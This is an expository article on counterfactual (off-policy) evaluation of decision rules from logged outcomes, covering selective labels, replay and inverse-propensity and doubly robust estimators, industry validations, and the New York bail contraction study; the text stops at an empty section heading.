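# Counterfactual evaluation of decision policies from logged outcomes

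## Scoring a decision rule on cases it did not decide

Counterfactual evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would have performed on cases that somebody else decided. The typical user is a reviewer with records of thousands of past decisions and their outcomes, such as loans and repayments, bail hearings and court attendance, or treatments and survival. Before anyone tries a different rule on real people, the reviewer wants to know whether it would have done better. Machine-learning researchers call this task off-policy evaluation, with "policy" meaning a decision rule.

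A live experiment would answer the question more directly, but it exposes people to an unvetted rule. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) lists medicine, digital advertising and recommendation systems as areas where live experiments can be costly or unethical. Its running example is a streaming service whose home page shows each visitor one prominent recommendation. The firm keeps revising the software that picks the recommendation, and screens candidate versions against historical data before any user is exposed to them.

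The other obvious approach, reading the old decisions one by one, soon reaches its limits. A single outcome is weak evidence about a single decision, since a sound loan can still go bad. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that people who overrule an algorithm can be right on the information they had and look wrong afterwards, because chance affects the outcome. The number of decisions is a further obstacle. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that correcting individual errors is too weak a way to govern online platforms, and that lawmakers should look at the systemic decisions that come before any single case. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, add to the difficulty because they also act quickly. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, offers a commentator's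 rough guess that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of automated systems weakens the judgment an overseer needs. Reviewers therefore ask how things turn out on average over all the cases the rule would handle.

### The quantity to estimate

A small lender can serve as the example. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting as a graduate student for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its microloan decisions. Each application is a *case*, and x is everything the file records about it. The *action*, a, is to lend or to refuse. The *outcome*, Y, is whatever the reviewer cares about and can score, which here is the lender's gain or loss on the application. The *logging rule* is the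 human loan officers who made the decisions in the files. The *target rule* is the software that might replace them, which decided none of these cases.

A *potential outcome*, Y(a), is the outcome a case would have if it received action a. Every application has two of them, Y(lend) and Y(refuse), and only one ever becomes a fact. With these pieces the value of a rule π is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, Y(a)\Big]$$

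Here π(a | x) is the probability that the rule takes action a in a case with recorded facts x. The formula multiplies that probability by the outcome the action would bring, sums over all available actions (Σ), and averages over all cases where the rule would apply (E). V(π) is therefore the average outcome if π made every decision.

Suppose a loan to one applicant would earn the lender $50, a refusal earns nothing, and the rule lends to such applicants 80% of the time. That applicant contributes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = $40 to the average. Many real rules are fixed formulas that always choose the same action given the same facts. For them, π(a | x) is 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, so the sum equals the outcome of the action the rule would choose.

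The difficulty is that the file records Y(a), the outcome under action a, only for the action the loan officer took. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The reviewer can use the recorded outcome if the target rule would have chosen the same action, but otherwise has to estimate the missing outcome from other cases.

Y also has to measure the right thing, because a better estimate of V(π) does not fix a badly chosen Y. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that a dataset records from the one that decision-makers care about. The recorded outcome is often an imperfect proxy for the other. Liu and colleagues describe a widely deployed health care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Its predictions looked well calibrated across racial groups when checked against costs.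 But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care, and researchers who used more direct measures of need found significant racial disparities in the predictions.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

A model trained on the records that predicts the recorded outcomes well still needs this kind of evaluation before it is allowed to decide, because those outcomes followed from the logging rule's actions. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts outcomes under that rule, while V(π) depends on the outcomes that would follow if π chose the actions.

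van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, construct a medical example. A cancer center wants to give fewer end-stage patients palliative radiotherapy, because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat the patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model gives them poor odds and the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The new rule withholds treatment from exactly the patients it would have helped.

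In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70% of them survive six months with treatment, against 68% without. For fast-growing tumors, survival is 50% with treatment and 30% without. When the center treated everyone, 60% of all patients survived. The new rule treats only slow-growing tumors, so survival stays at 70% in that group but drops to 30% in the fast-growing group, and overall survival falls to 50%. Treating only the fast-growing tumors would have spared the same number of patients the side effects and kept overall survival at 59%. Under the new rule, the survival gap between the patients the model ranks high and those it ranks low doubles from 20 points to 40, so anyone who monitored the model's accuracy would consider the deployment a success.

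The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but the same mismatch occurs in real programs. Liu and colleagues describe a US scheme that sent unemployed people to mandatory job services if a model predicted that they would stay on benefits for a long time. The model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A model is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match the observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decision making, because if acting on it had changed anyone's outcome, the old predictions would no longer fit.

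Prediction alone is sometimes enough. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier paper by Kleinberg and others. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain and its benefit in the rain is obvious. Bail is fairly similar. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so an evaluator does not need to estimate the effect of jail on attendance and only has to predict who would miss court if released. But that prediction has to hold for every defendant the target rule would release, including those the judges kept in jail.

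### When other cases can fill the blanks

The reviewer fills a blank by substitution. For applicants with recorded facts x, the value formula needs the average of Y(lend) over all of them. The records contain the average outcome among those who actually got a loan. Write A for the action that the logging rule took, and the substitution is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a, x]$$

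The value formula requires the left side, and the right side is an average we can compute from the files. Substituting the right side for the left in the formula, for every action and every kind of case, removes every unobserved quantity from V(π). How precisely we can estimate those averages from a finite log is a separate question about estimators and their variance. Whether the two sides are equal depends on three conditions.

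*No hidden information*, also called unconfoundedness or ignorability, means that among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of action is unrelated to how the case would have turned out. The condition fails when the decision-maker acts on something relevant that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's demeanor or a remark in a phone call to a social worker. In lending, applicants who got loans would then differ from those who did not in ways the file doesn't show, so the average outcome for one group would be a wrong estimate for the other. Shroff, Feller and Goel describe assuming this condition as a common strategy for predicting what an algorithmic rule will do before deployment. The assumption is safe if a lottery with known odds chose the actions, as in the streaming example of Douglas and colleagues. It is usually doubtful with human decision-makers, and the records can't be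 used to test it. Liu and colleagues point out that the reviewer has to reason about hidden information from knowledge of the field or from some outside source.

Overlap requires that the logging rule sometimes took each action that the target rule would take, in similar cases. If the loan officers never lent to anyone without a fixed address, the log has no outcomes for such loans, and the reviewer can only extrapolate. This much overlap is enough for evaluating a given target rule. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on learning and evaluating rules from logs, sets a stronger condition for training a new rule by gradient methods, which is that every action must have some chance of being taken in every case. A reviewer can at least look for gaps in overlap by counting cases in the log.

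Overlap and the absence of hidden information are often hard to achieve together. When a lender follows a published formula exactly, hidden information cannot affect its decisions, but the lender also treats identical files identically, so the log contains no outcomes for the alternative decision. Human officers do treat identical files differently, but often because they know something the file omits. Deliberate randomization satisfies both conditions, which makes it very valuable in a log.

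*Stable conditions.* The cases and the world must stay as they were, and an action must have the same effect whoever chooses it. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) assumes that individuals, each with a full set of potential outcomes, keep arriving from one unchanging population. Real populations change. Liu and colleagues cite the phrase "zombie predictions" for risk scores that rest on data from before a reform and so overestimate the risk of people who now live under better conditions. D'Amour explains that the notation Y(a) assumes the outcome depends only on the decision applied to that case, not on whether a person or a machine made it or on what happened in other cases. Douglas and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation, but note that it can fail on a social platform, where one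 user's recommendation affects another user. A new rule can also change which cases arrive, as when word spreads that a lender has become generous and different people apply.

### Outcomes that exist only for one decision

In lending and bail, whether an outcome is recorded depends on the decision. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem. Labels (recorded outcomes) are selective if they exist only for cases decided one way. A court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases the defendant. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* adds the example of hiring, where an employer never sees the work of the applicants it rejected.

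D'Amour found that cases in which the software was stricter than the loan officers posed no problem. An officer had approved the loan, the software would have refused it, and the repayment record showed which decision was right. Where the officer had refused and the software would have lent, there was no repayment record, which makes the comparison very hard. The two kinds of error also harm different people. A default appears in the lender's accounts, but no file records the loss to an applicant who was refused a loan and would have repaid it.

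An example shows how far off an estimate can be. A judge sees 100 young defendants whose files are alike in every recorded respect. In the courtroom, 40 of them show a warning sign that no file mentions, and the judge jails those 40. The judge releases the other 60, of whom 6 miss their court date. A reviewer wants to evaluate a more lenient target rule that releases all young defendants with files like these. The reviewer applies the 10% failure rate among the released to the 40 in jail, which adds 4 missed dates to the 6 observed, and estimates that the new rule would lead to 10 missed dates per 100 defendants.

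Suppose the judge read the sign correctly, and half of the 40 would have missed court. Then the new rule produces 6 + 20 = 26 missed dates, a true rate of 26%. More data of the same kind would not correct the estimate. Even with 100,000 defendants, it would only get closer to 10%. A model that predicts a 10% risk for young defendants would also pass any accuracy check on the recorded outcomes, because 10% is the correct rate among those who have them.

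Now suppose the sign meant nothing and the judge was reacting to ordinary nervousness. Then about 4 of the 40 would have missed court, and the estimate of 10% is correct. The files are identical in both versions. If the reviewer assumes nothing about the 40, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works through this choice in general form. When the judge sees more than the recorded facts, the paper reports partial results for particular measures of error. To get a single number, it assumes that overlap holds and that, among cases with the same recorded facts, outcomes are missing as if at random.

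Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem. In the existing files, overlap looks healthy because the judge released 60% of defendants with these recorded facts. If a clerk had noted the warning sign, the reviewer would see that the judge released none of the defendants who showed it, and would know that their outcomes after release were missing instead of relying on a wrong estimate. Observing those outcomes requires that some defendants with the sign be released, either because another judge gives the sign less weight or because release is decided by chance.

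## News recommendations logged with known randomness

A website loses little by choosing some of its content at random. In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, the Today Module, featured one story at a time from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. Yahoo assigned a random share of its traffic to a "random bucket", where every story in the pool was equally likely to be shown. For each visit, Yahoo logged the story shown, whether the visitor clicked, and some information about the visitor (age group, gender, location and reading habits on Yahoo).

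The lottery rules out hidden information and guarantees overlap, so the evaluator needs only stable conditions and enough data.

### Replaying the log

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used the random bucket to compare programs that pick a story for each visitor. The method, known as replay, goes through the recorded visits in order. At each visit, the evaluator gives the target rule the visitor's recorded facts and notes which story it picks. If the random draw showed the visitor that same story, the evaluator includes the click or non-click in the average. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit.

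Discarding the mismatches does not distort the average, because each story shown was picked at random, regardless of the visitor. With K stories in the pool, every visit has a 1/K chance of a match, whichever story the target rule would pick. The matched visits are therefore a random sample of all visits, and in each one the visitor saw the story that the target rule would have shown.

The argument also covers programs that adjust their picks as they learn from clicks. In replay, such a program learns only from the visits that count. Given the same history, the next counted visit pairs a fresh random visitor with the program's own pick, as on the real site. From this, Li and colleagues prove by induction that any sequence of counted visits is as probable in replay as it would be live.

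The researchers tuned the programs on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009 and compared them on about 36 million from the following week. A program called LinUCB, which predicts clicks from recorded facts about the visitor and gives extra exposure to stories it has little data on, drew an estimated 12.5% more clicks than a standard program that treated all visitors alike. The estimate came from replay, and nobody had yet shown that replay estimates match results on live traffic.

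The same team ran that check in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010). For the first ten days of November 2009, a separate group of live visitors always saw the story with the highest estimated click rate, with estimates updated every five minutes. The team then replayed these picks on about 40 million visits from the random bucket. With about 20 stories in the pool, roughly 2 million visits would match. The offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views and for the rule's overall rate each day. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matches, as theory predicts. Yahoo kept the true click rates secret, so the paper plots relative rates and gives no single error figure.

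This agreement required one correction. Live visitors saw the same winning story repeatedly, while visitors in the random bucket saw a changing selection, and people probably click less on a story they have already passed over. The team therefore counted a visitor's consecutive views of one story as a single view. The random log and the live test also covered the same ten days and the same stories. The experiment is therefore good evidence that replay corrects for a change of rule, but it didn't test whether a log from one month can be used to predict clicks in the next.

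The evidence for learning programs is more indirect. Business rules sometimes forced a story onto the live page for a set time, and the log did not record when. The team therefore divided each program's offline click rate by its live click rate for each day and checked whether the ratio was the same across programs. One program showed everybody the most popular story, and another showed the most popular story within each of 18 groups defined by age and gender. Over 16 days, their ratios fell along a line with a slope of 1.019, where 1 would mean equal distortion. A comparison with a fully personalized program over 18 days in 2010 gave a slope of 1.113. Li and colleagues take this as proof that offline comparisons between programs are reliable. That seems a little generous, because a discrepancy of 11% is nearly as large as the 12.5% gain in the earlier paper, although this test did not include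 LinUCB.

### Weighting the recorded outcomes

This simple form of replay requires the site to show each story with equal probability. If it shows some stories more often than others, the matches over-represent visitors for whom the target rule picks a frequently shown story. The remedy, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for survey sampling, is to weight each observation by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. A visitor who saw a story that had a 1-in-5 chance of appearing counts as five visitors.

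Write π₀ for the logging rule, and let $w_i$ be the importance weight of case i, the target rule's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging rule's probability of it. The *inverse-propensity estimator* averages the weighted outcomes over all N cases in the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(A_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i \mid x_i)}$$

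"Propensity" is the statisticians' word for the probability of an action. To see that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many possible logs, take cases with the same recorded facts x. The logging rule takes action a with probability π₀(a | x), so the expected weighted outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[wY \mid x] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x]$$

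The logging probabilities cancel. Averaging the right-hand side over all cases gives V(π), the quantity the reviewer wants.

This calculation depends on both conditions on the log. Writing E[Y(a) | x] for the average outcome of the cases that received action a requires that there be no hidden information, and the cancellation requires π₀ to be above zero wherever π is. If the site never showed a story that the target rule would pick, that story's term is missing from the sum, which has the same effect as assuming nobody would click on it.

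### When the logged action is rare

An unbiased estimate can still be useless. Suppose that a log covers 1,000 visitors, that the target rule always shows article B, and that 10% of visitors would click on B. If the site showed B with probability p, each visitor who saw it has weight 1/p and everyone else has weight 0. One visitor's weighted outcome is then 1/p with probability 0.1p, and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.1 and its mean square is 0.1/p, which gives a variance of 0.1/p − 0.1². The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

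$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1/p - 0.1^2}{1000}}$$

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who see B, on average | 200 | 10 |
| Clicks on B, on average | 20 | 1 |
| Weight of each click | 5 | 100 |
| Effect of one extra click on the estimate | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Standard error | 0.022 | 0.100 |

At p = 0.01, the standard error is as large as the click rate. About 37% of such logs contain no clicks on B, so the estimate is zero. Another 37% contain exactly one click, and the estimate happens to be correct. In the rest, the estimate is 20% or more. The errors average out over many logs, but the reviewer has only one. Getting the standard error back down to 0.022 would take about 20,000 visitors. When a rule makes a long series of decisions about the same case, as in intensive care, the weights multiply and the problem gets much worse.

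Practitioners check for this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising at Meta, uses it to detect logs in which a few cases dominate. In the example, the effective sample size is 200 when 200 visitors saw B, and 10 when 10 did.

The usual fixes accept some bias in return for less variance. One of them, *clipping*, caps the weights. With p = 0.01 and a cap of 20, each click counts for 20 visitors instead of 100. The standard error drops from 0.100 to 0.020, but the estimates now center on 2% instead of 10%. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance, falls from 0.100 to 0.082, so clipping has helped by the usual measure. But the reviewer would now report, with a narrow margin of error, a click rate for B that is far too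 low. The example is extreme because every useful weight is over the cap. In a typical log, the cap affects only a few cases and the bias is smaller, but the bias always comes from actions that the old rule rarely chose, and these are often where a new rule differs.

*Self-normalization* divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by N:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

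The weights average 1 in the long run, so the two versions agree in a large log. In a small log, B may by chance be shown to too many visitors, which raises both the numerator and the denominator, so much of the error cancels. For a fixed rule and a lottery with equal odds, this estimator is the replay average. It is generally somewhat biased in a finite log, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. With 10% clicks and p = 0.2, it lowers the standard error only from 0.022 to 0.021, but if 90% of visitors clicked, the standard error would fall from 0.061 to 0.021.

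Self-normalization can greatly reduce error when weights are extreme. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a simulation with ranked lists of 14 items, where self-normalizing an inverse-propensity estimator raised its squared bias from 1.05 to 4.04 but cut its mean squared error from 315 to 10.6. It is often better to subtract a fixed baseline from every outcome before weighting and add it back at the end. This causes no bias, since the weights average 1, and it makes the values being weighted smaller. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large logs, the best baseline gives a mean squared error at least as low as self-normalization.

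### Predicting the outcomes instead

The *direct estimator* does without weights. The evaluator fits a model q̂(x, a) to the log that predicts the outcome of action a in a case with facts x, and then averages the predictions for the actions the target rule would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i, a)$$

This method imputes an outcome for every case. The estimate is steady because no single click can be weighted a hundredfold, and the evaluator does not need the logging probabilities. Its weakness is bias. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the model is fitted without regard to the target rule. It may be most accurate for actions the old rule took often and poor for those the target rule favors.

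Their *doubly robust estimator* uses the predictions as a baseline that varies from case to case, and then corrects them with the weighted errors that the log reveals:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i, a) + \hat w_i\big(Y_i - \hat q(x_i, A_i)\big)\Big]$$

The hat on w allows for logging probabilities that somebody had to estimate. The estimator is consistent, meaning that it settles on the true value as the log grows, if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right. The proof takes a few lines. Consider cases with facts x in which the target rule always takes action a. Let q be the true average outcome and q̂ the predicted one, and let p be the true logging probability and p̂ the one in the weights. The prediction contributes q̂. With probability p the log also contains an outcome for action a, which misses the prediction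 by q − q̂ on average and carries weight 1/p̂. The expected total is q̂ + (p/p̂)(q − q̂), so the bias is

$$\hat q + \frac{p}{\hat p}(q - \hat q) - q = (\hat q - q)\Big(1 - \frac{p}{\hat p}\Big)$$

The bias is the error of the outcome model q̂ multiplied by the relative error of the probabilities p̂. It goes to zero if either q̂ approaches q or p̂ approaches p, as long as the other error stays bounded, which requires that p̂ not shrink toward zero. By the law of large numbers, the average over the log then converges to V(π). If the target rule randomizes, the bias is the average of this product over the rule's actions. The proof treats q̂ and p̂ as fixed, so evaluators usually fit them on a separate part of the log.

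Suppose the model predicts a 7% click rate for article B when the true rate is 10%, and the log records the probability of showing B as 0.25 when it was 0.2. The direct estimate centers on 7% and the inverse-propensity estimate on 8%. The doubly robust estimate centers on 9.4%, because its error is the model's 3-point error multiplied by the 20% error in the inverse-propensity weight, or 0.6 points. With a badly wrong recorded probability, such as 0.05, the doubly robust estimate would center on 19%, which is much worse than the model's estimate alone.

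Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification data sets, where the right answers are known. In each of 500 repetitions, they revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen label per case and hid the rest. On the largest set, 20,000 examples of 26 letters, the direct estimator was typically off by 0.213 when estimating an error rate between 0 and 1, and nearly all of that was bias. Inverse-propensity weighting was off by 0.049 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.030. On a set of only 336 cases, the direct estimator (0.129) did slightly better than weighting (0.137), and the doubly robust estimator was again best (0.101). The tests used the exact probabilities with which labels were chosen, which favors weighting and the doubly robust estimator because both rely on those probabilities.

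The doubly robust estimate does not correct for unrecorded information, because every quantity in the proof is an average over cases with the same recorded facts. In the earlier bail example, if the judge read the warning sign correctly, the doubly robust estimate would be as far off as the simple one.

### Paying for randomness in advance

To keep future rules testable, a firm has to show some visitors stories that it believes are worse. Suppose its best story draws clicks from 12% of visitors and a randomly chosen one from 6%. If the firm shows random stories to 1% of a million visitors, it loses about 600 clicks out of 120,000. It gains 10,000 records that can test any rule for choosing among those stories, including rules devised later.

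Some companies routinely log randomized choices. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), Netflix holds out a small fraction of traffic for randomized choices of artwork and video previews, and logs the exact probability of each choice. Its main offline measure for both is inverse-propensity weighting on that traffic. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a program that chose among five push messages and made 10% of its choices uniformly at random.

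The best way to randomize depends on what the firm already knows. Douglas and colleagues prove that equal odds give the smallest worst-case error when the firm knows neither the target rule nor the click rates. But in a big catalog, equal odds waste most of the data. In one of their simulations, the catalog had 10,000 items and the target rule picked among the ten best. There, 1,000 records from a log that favored promising items were as informative as 100,000 records logged with equal odds.

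If the firm knows both the target rule and the click rates, the best logging probability for each item is proportional to the target rule's probability times the square root of the item's click rate. Suppose that 90% of visitors would click on one item and 10% on another, and that the target rule shows the popular item only 10% of the time. The best log shows it 25% of the time. The extra exposure helps because rare clicks with large weights make the estimate jump. A firm that doesn't know its future rules can favor the items that look good while still giving the others some chance, an approach the paper calls "soft-greedy." Dropping weak items altogether can reduce the total error in a small log, but the resulting bias remains no matter how much data the firm collects.

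Courts and hospitals can rarely randomize decisions to gather data as a news site does, because a bad decision can do far more harm. A dull story wastes a few seconds of a visitor's time, but a random decision could jail a defendant for no reason connected with the case, or give a patient a treatment that the doctor thinks is worse and that the patient may die of. Doctors do assign treatments at random in clinical trials, but normally with consent and where experts disagree about which treatment is better. Such trials leave out the actions that everybody avoids, which are the ones with the least data. Hospitals and courts also have far fewer cases than a front page with millions of visits a day, so each random decision adds less precision relative to what is at stake.

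Random selection is easier to defend when it can only approve applicants, never refuse them. Suppose a lender that refuses 10,000 applicants a year decides to approve 2% of them at random. If 60 of those 200 borrowers default, the lender can estimate the default rate among refused applicants at about 30%, with a 95% margin of roughly 6 points either way. Without the random approvals, its records were compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%. If a default costs $1,000 and a repaid loan earns $150, the experiment costs $39,000. A target rule that would approve only one in 20 of the refused applicants would approve about ten of the 200, which allows only a rough estimate of how that rule would perform.

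Randomization would also work in the bail example. Releasing 50 of 1,000 jailed defendants at random would be enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 50% one, and so to show whether the judge's warning sign predicted failure. But a mistaken release may harm a victim who never agreed to take part, and a court would have to justify treating similar defendants differently.

### Offline estimates against live tests

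Recommendation companies can check their offline estimates against the live experiments they run all the time. These are usually A/B tests, which assign users at random to one of two versions. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, made this check for the rows of titles on Netflix's home page. They used logged exploration probabilities to estimate how much viewing would be lost if a row were removed, with self-normalized weights, a lower limit of 0.0001 on the probabilities and at least 100 observations per row. Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects. This is a strong result for a small number of tests, but removing a row is a simpler change than replacing the whole recommendation rule.

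*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports weaker results. Across 30 experiments, counterfactual estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with later A/B tests of the same changes, which means they explained about 42% of the variation. The estimates came from running the old and new ranking programs on the same live queries, so the data were fresher than those in an old log. The estimates were wrong mainly because both programs used the same record of the user's recent behavior, whereas in a full A/B test each program would influence that record.

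The Meta study by Malmir and colleagues covered six ad-ranking rules that each served a share of live traffic, so their true click rates were known. The logs didn't include the probabilities of showing each ad, because auctions and business rules intervene after the ranking, so the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier. The doubly robust estimates missed the true click rates by about 2% on average, the inverse-propensity-weighted estimates by 4.1%, and the direct estimates by 11.6% to 14.1%.

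Picking the best of the five candidate rules was much harder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Inverse-propensity weighting succeeded 24% of the time and the doubly robust versions 38% to 44%. The best direct estimator succeeded 40% of the time despite its large errors, probably because they were similar for all the candidates. Its estimates for the top two rules were only 0.15% apart, so even a 2% error was far too large to tell them apart. In simulations where the candidates differed by steps of about 5% and overlap was good, the doubly robust estimators found the best one at least 99% of the time. With poor overlap they found it 82% to 90% of the time.

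The researchers recommend a live test for the near-tied rules at Meta. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) applies off-policy evaluation to such tests by treating the random assignment of users to two rules as a logging rule with known probabilities. Where both rules would show the same item, the user's response adds noise but no information about which rule is better. Weighting each outcome by the difference between the two rules' probabilities of showing the item removes those cases, and Jeunen proves that the resulting comparison is never less precise than the ordinary one.

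## New York bail decisions and the missing outcomes of jailed defendants

In New York City, the judge who hears a case is whoever is working in the courtroom that day, and some judges release far more people than others. Similar defendants can therefore be released or jailed before trial more or less by chance, even though no court makes these decisions by lottery. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used these differences between judges to estimate whether a rule based on a statistical model would make better bail decisions than the judges.

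### The hearings and the records

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, set bail that the defendant must post to go free, or order detention. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a required court date, while most states also count the risk of a new crime. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for whatever outcome the law required judges to predict, so in their New York results it means failure to appear unless they specify otherwise.

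The data cover arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. Of 1,460,462 cases, 758,027 reached a decision about release. In most of the others, the police had issued a ticket with a court date, or the case had ended at the first hearing. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The other 26.4%, including defendants who could not raise the bail money, stayed in jail and have no recorded outcome. A local nonprofit gave the judges a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the study compares its model with judges who had already seen that recommendation.

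The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, and assigns a predicted risk to each resulting group. Boosting adds many small trees together, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and trained the model on the released defendants among 80% of the rest. They measured its performance on the other 20%, which contained 110,938 cases.

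Given two released defendants, one who missed court and one who did not, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who missed court about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Whether the model would improve decisions also depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk, since even a weak model would help if judges decided by coin toss, but no model could help if their ranking were already perfect.

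Among the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest, it predicted that 62.6% would miss court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court, almost four times the average rate. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have known it and accepted it. A judge who thinks that jail does great harm might knowingly release people with a 50% risk and jail only those who seem worse. The records contain judges' decisions but not their estimates of risk, so one judge's files are not enough to tell whether that judge misjudged the risk or set a high bar for jail.

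### Contraction

Comparing judges offers a way around the missing outcomes. A strict judge jails defendants at a lower level of risk than a lenient one does. If both rank defendants well by risk, the people whom only the strict judge jails should be the riskiest of those the lenient judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by the same researchers, also addresses the missing outcomes. The method is now known as contraction because it starts with a group of released people and shrinks it.

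As with the microloans, the records are enough to score a rule that is stricter than the people who made them, because the outcomes of everyone released are on file. Contraction therefore only ever adds jailings:

1. Group the cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, so that the judges in each group saw similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used 577 groups with at least five judges each. The average group had 909 cases and 12.9 judges.
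2. Within each group, sort the judges into fifths by the share of defendants they release.
3. Take the cases of the most lenient fifth, who released 82.9% of defendants and jailed 17.1%.
4. Rank the people they released by predicted risk, and jail from the top down until the release rate equals that of a stricter fifth. The second-most-lenient judges released 76.3%, so the rule has to jail another 6.6% of all defendants.
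5. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and compare the count with what the stricter judges achieved.

Among 1,000 defendants, the 120 with the highest predicted risk include 66 whom the lenient judges released. The second fifth of judges jailed 66 more defendants than the lenient judges did, so all the extra jailings could have come from this high-risk group. Only 33.2% did, or about 22 people. The other 44 had lower predicted risk.

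Jailing more defendants reduces missed court dates somewhat, even if the judge chooses them at random. If lenient judges release 829 people, jailing 66 of them at random reduces missed court dates by 66/829, or about 8%, on average. The table shows this baseline beside the study's results.

| | Second fifth of judges | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra jailings per 1,000 defendants | 66 | 130 |
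| Fall in missed court dates, judges' own choices | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall if the same number were chosen at random | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| Fall if chosen by predicted risk | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Jailings by predicted risk that would match the judges' fall | 28 | 63 |

The stricter judges did only slightly better than chance in choosing which additional defendants to jail. Choosing by predicted risk did about twice as well as chance, and would have matched the judges' results with roughly half as many additional defendants jailed.

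The model learned only from released defendants, which may have made it worse at ranking jailed defendants. This is less of a problem in contraction, because a poor ranking leads to more missed court dates among people whose outcomes are recorded, which worsens the model's measured performance.

Contraction can evaluate only a narrow set of rules, however. Each rule keeps every jailing by the lenient judges and adds others chosen by the model, so it mixes human and statistical judgment. Contraction cannot evaluate any rule that releases more than 82.9% of defendants. It also depends on disagreement among judges. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, switching judges gives no information about what such people would do if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this limitation and proposes adding these cases to the training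 data with the outcome that the experts' shared decision implies. That is sensible if the judges agree because of their expertise, but if they share a prejudice, it adds that prejudice to the data.

### Whether the lenient judges knew more

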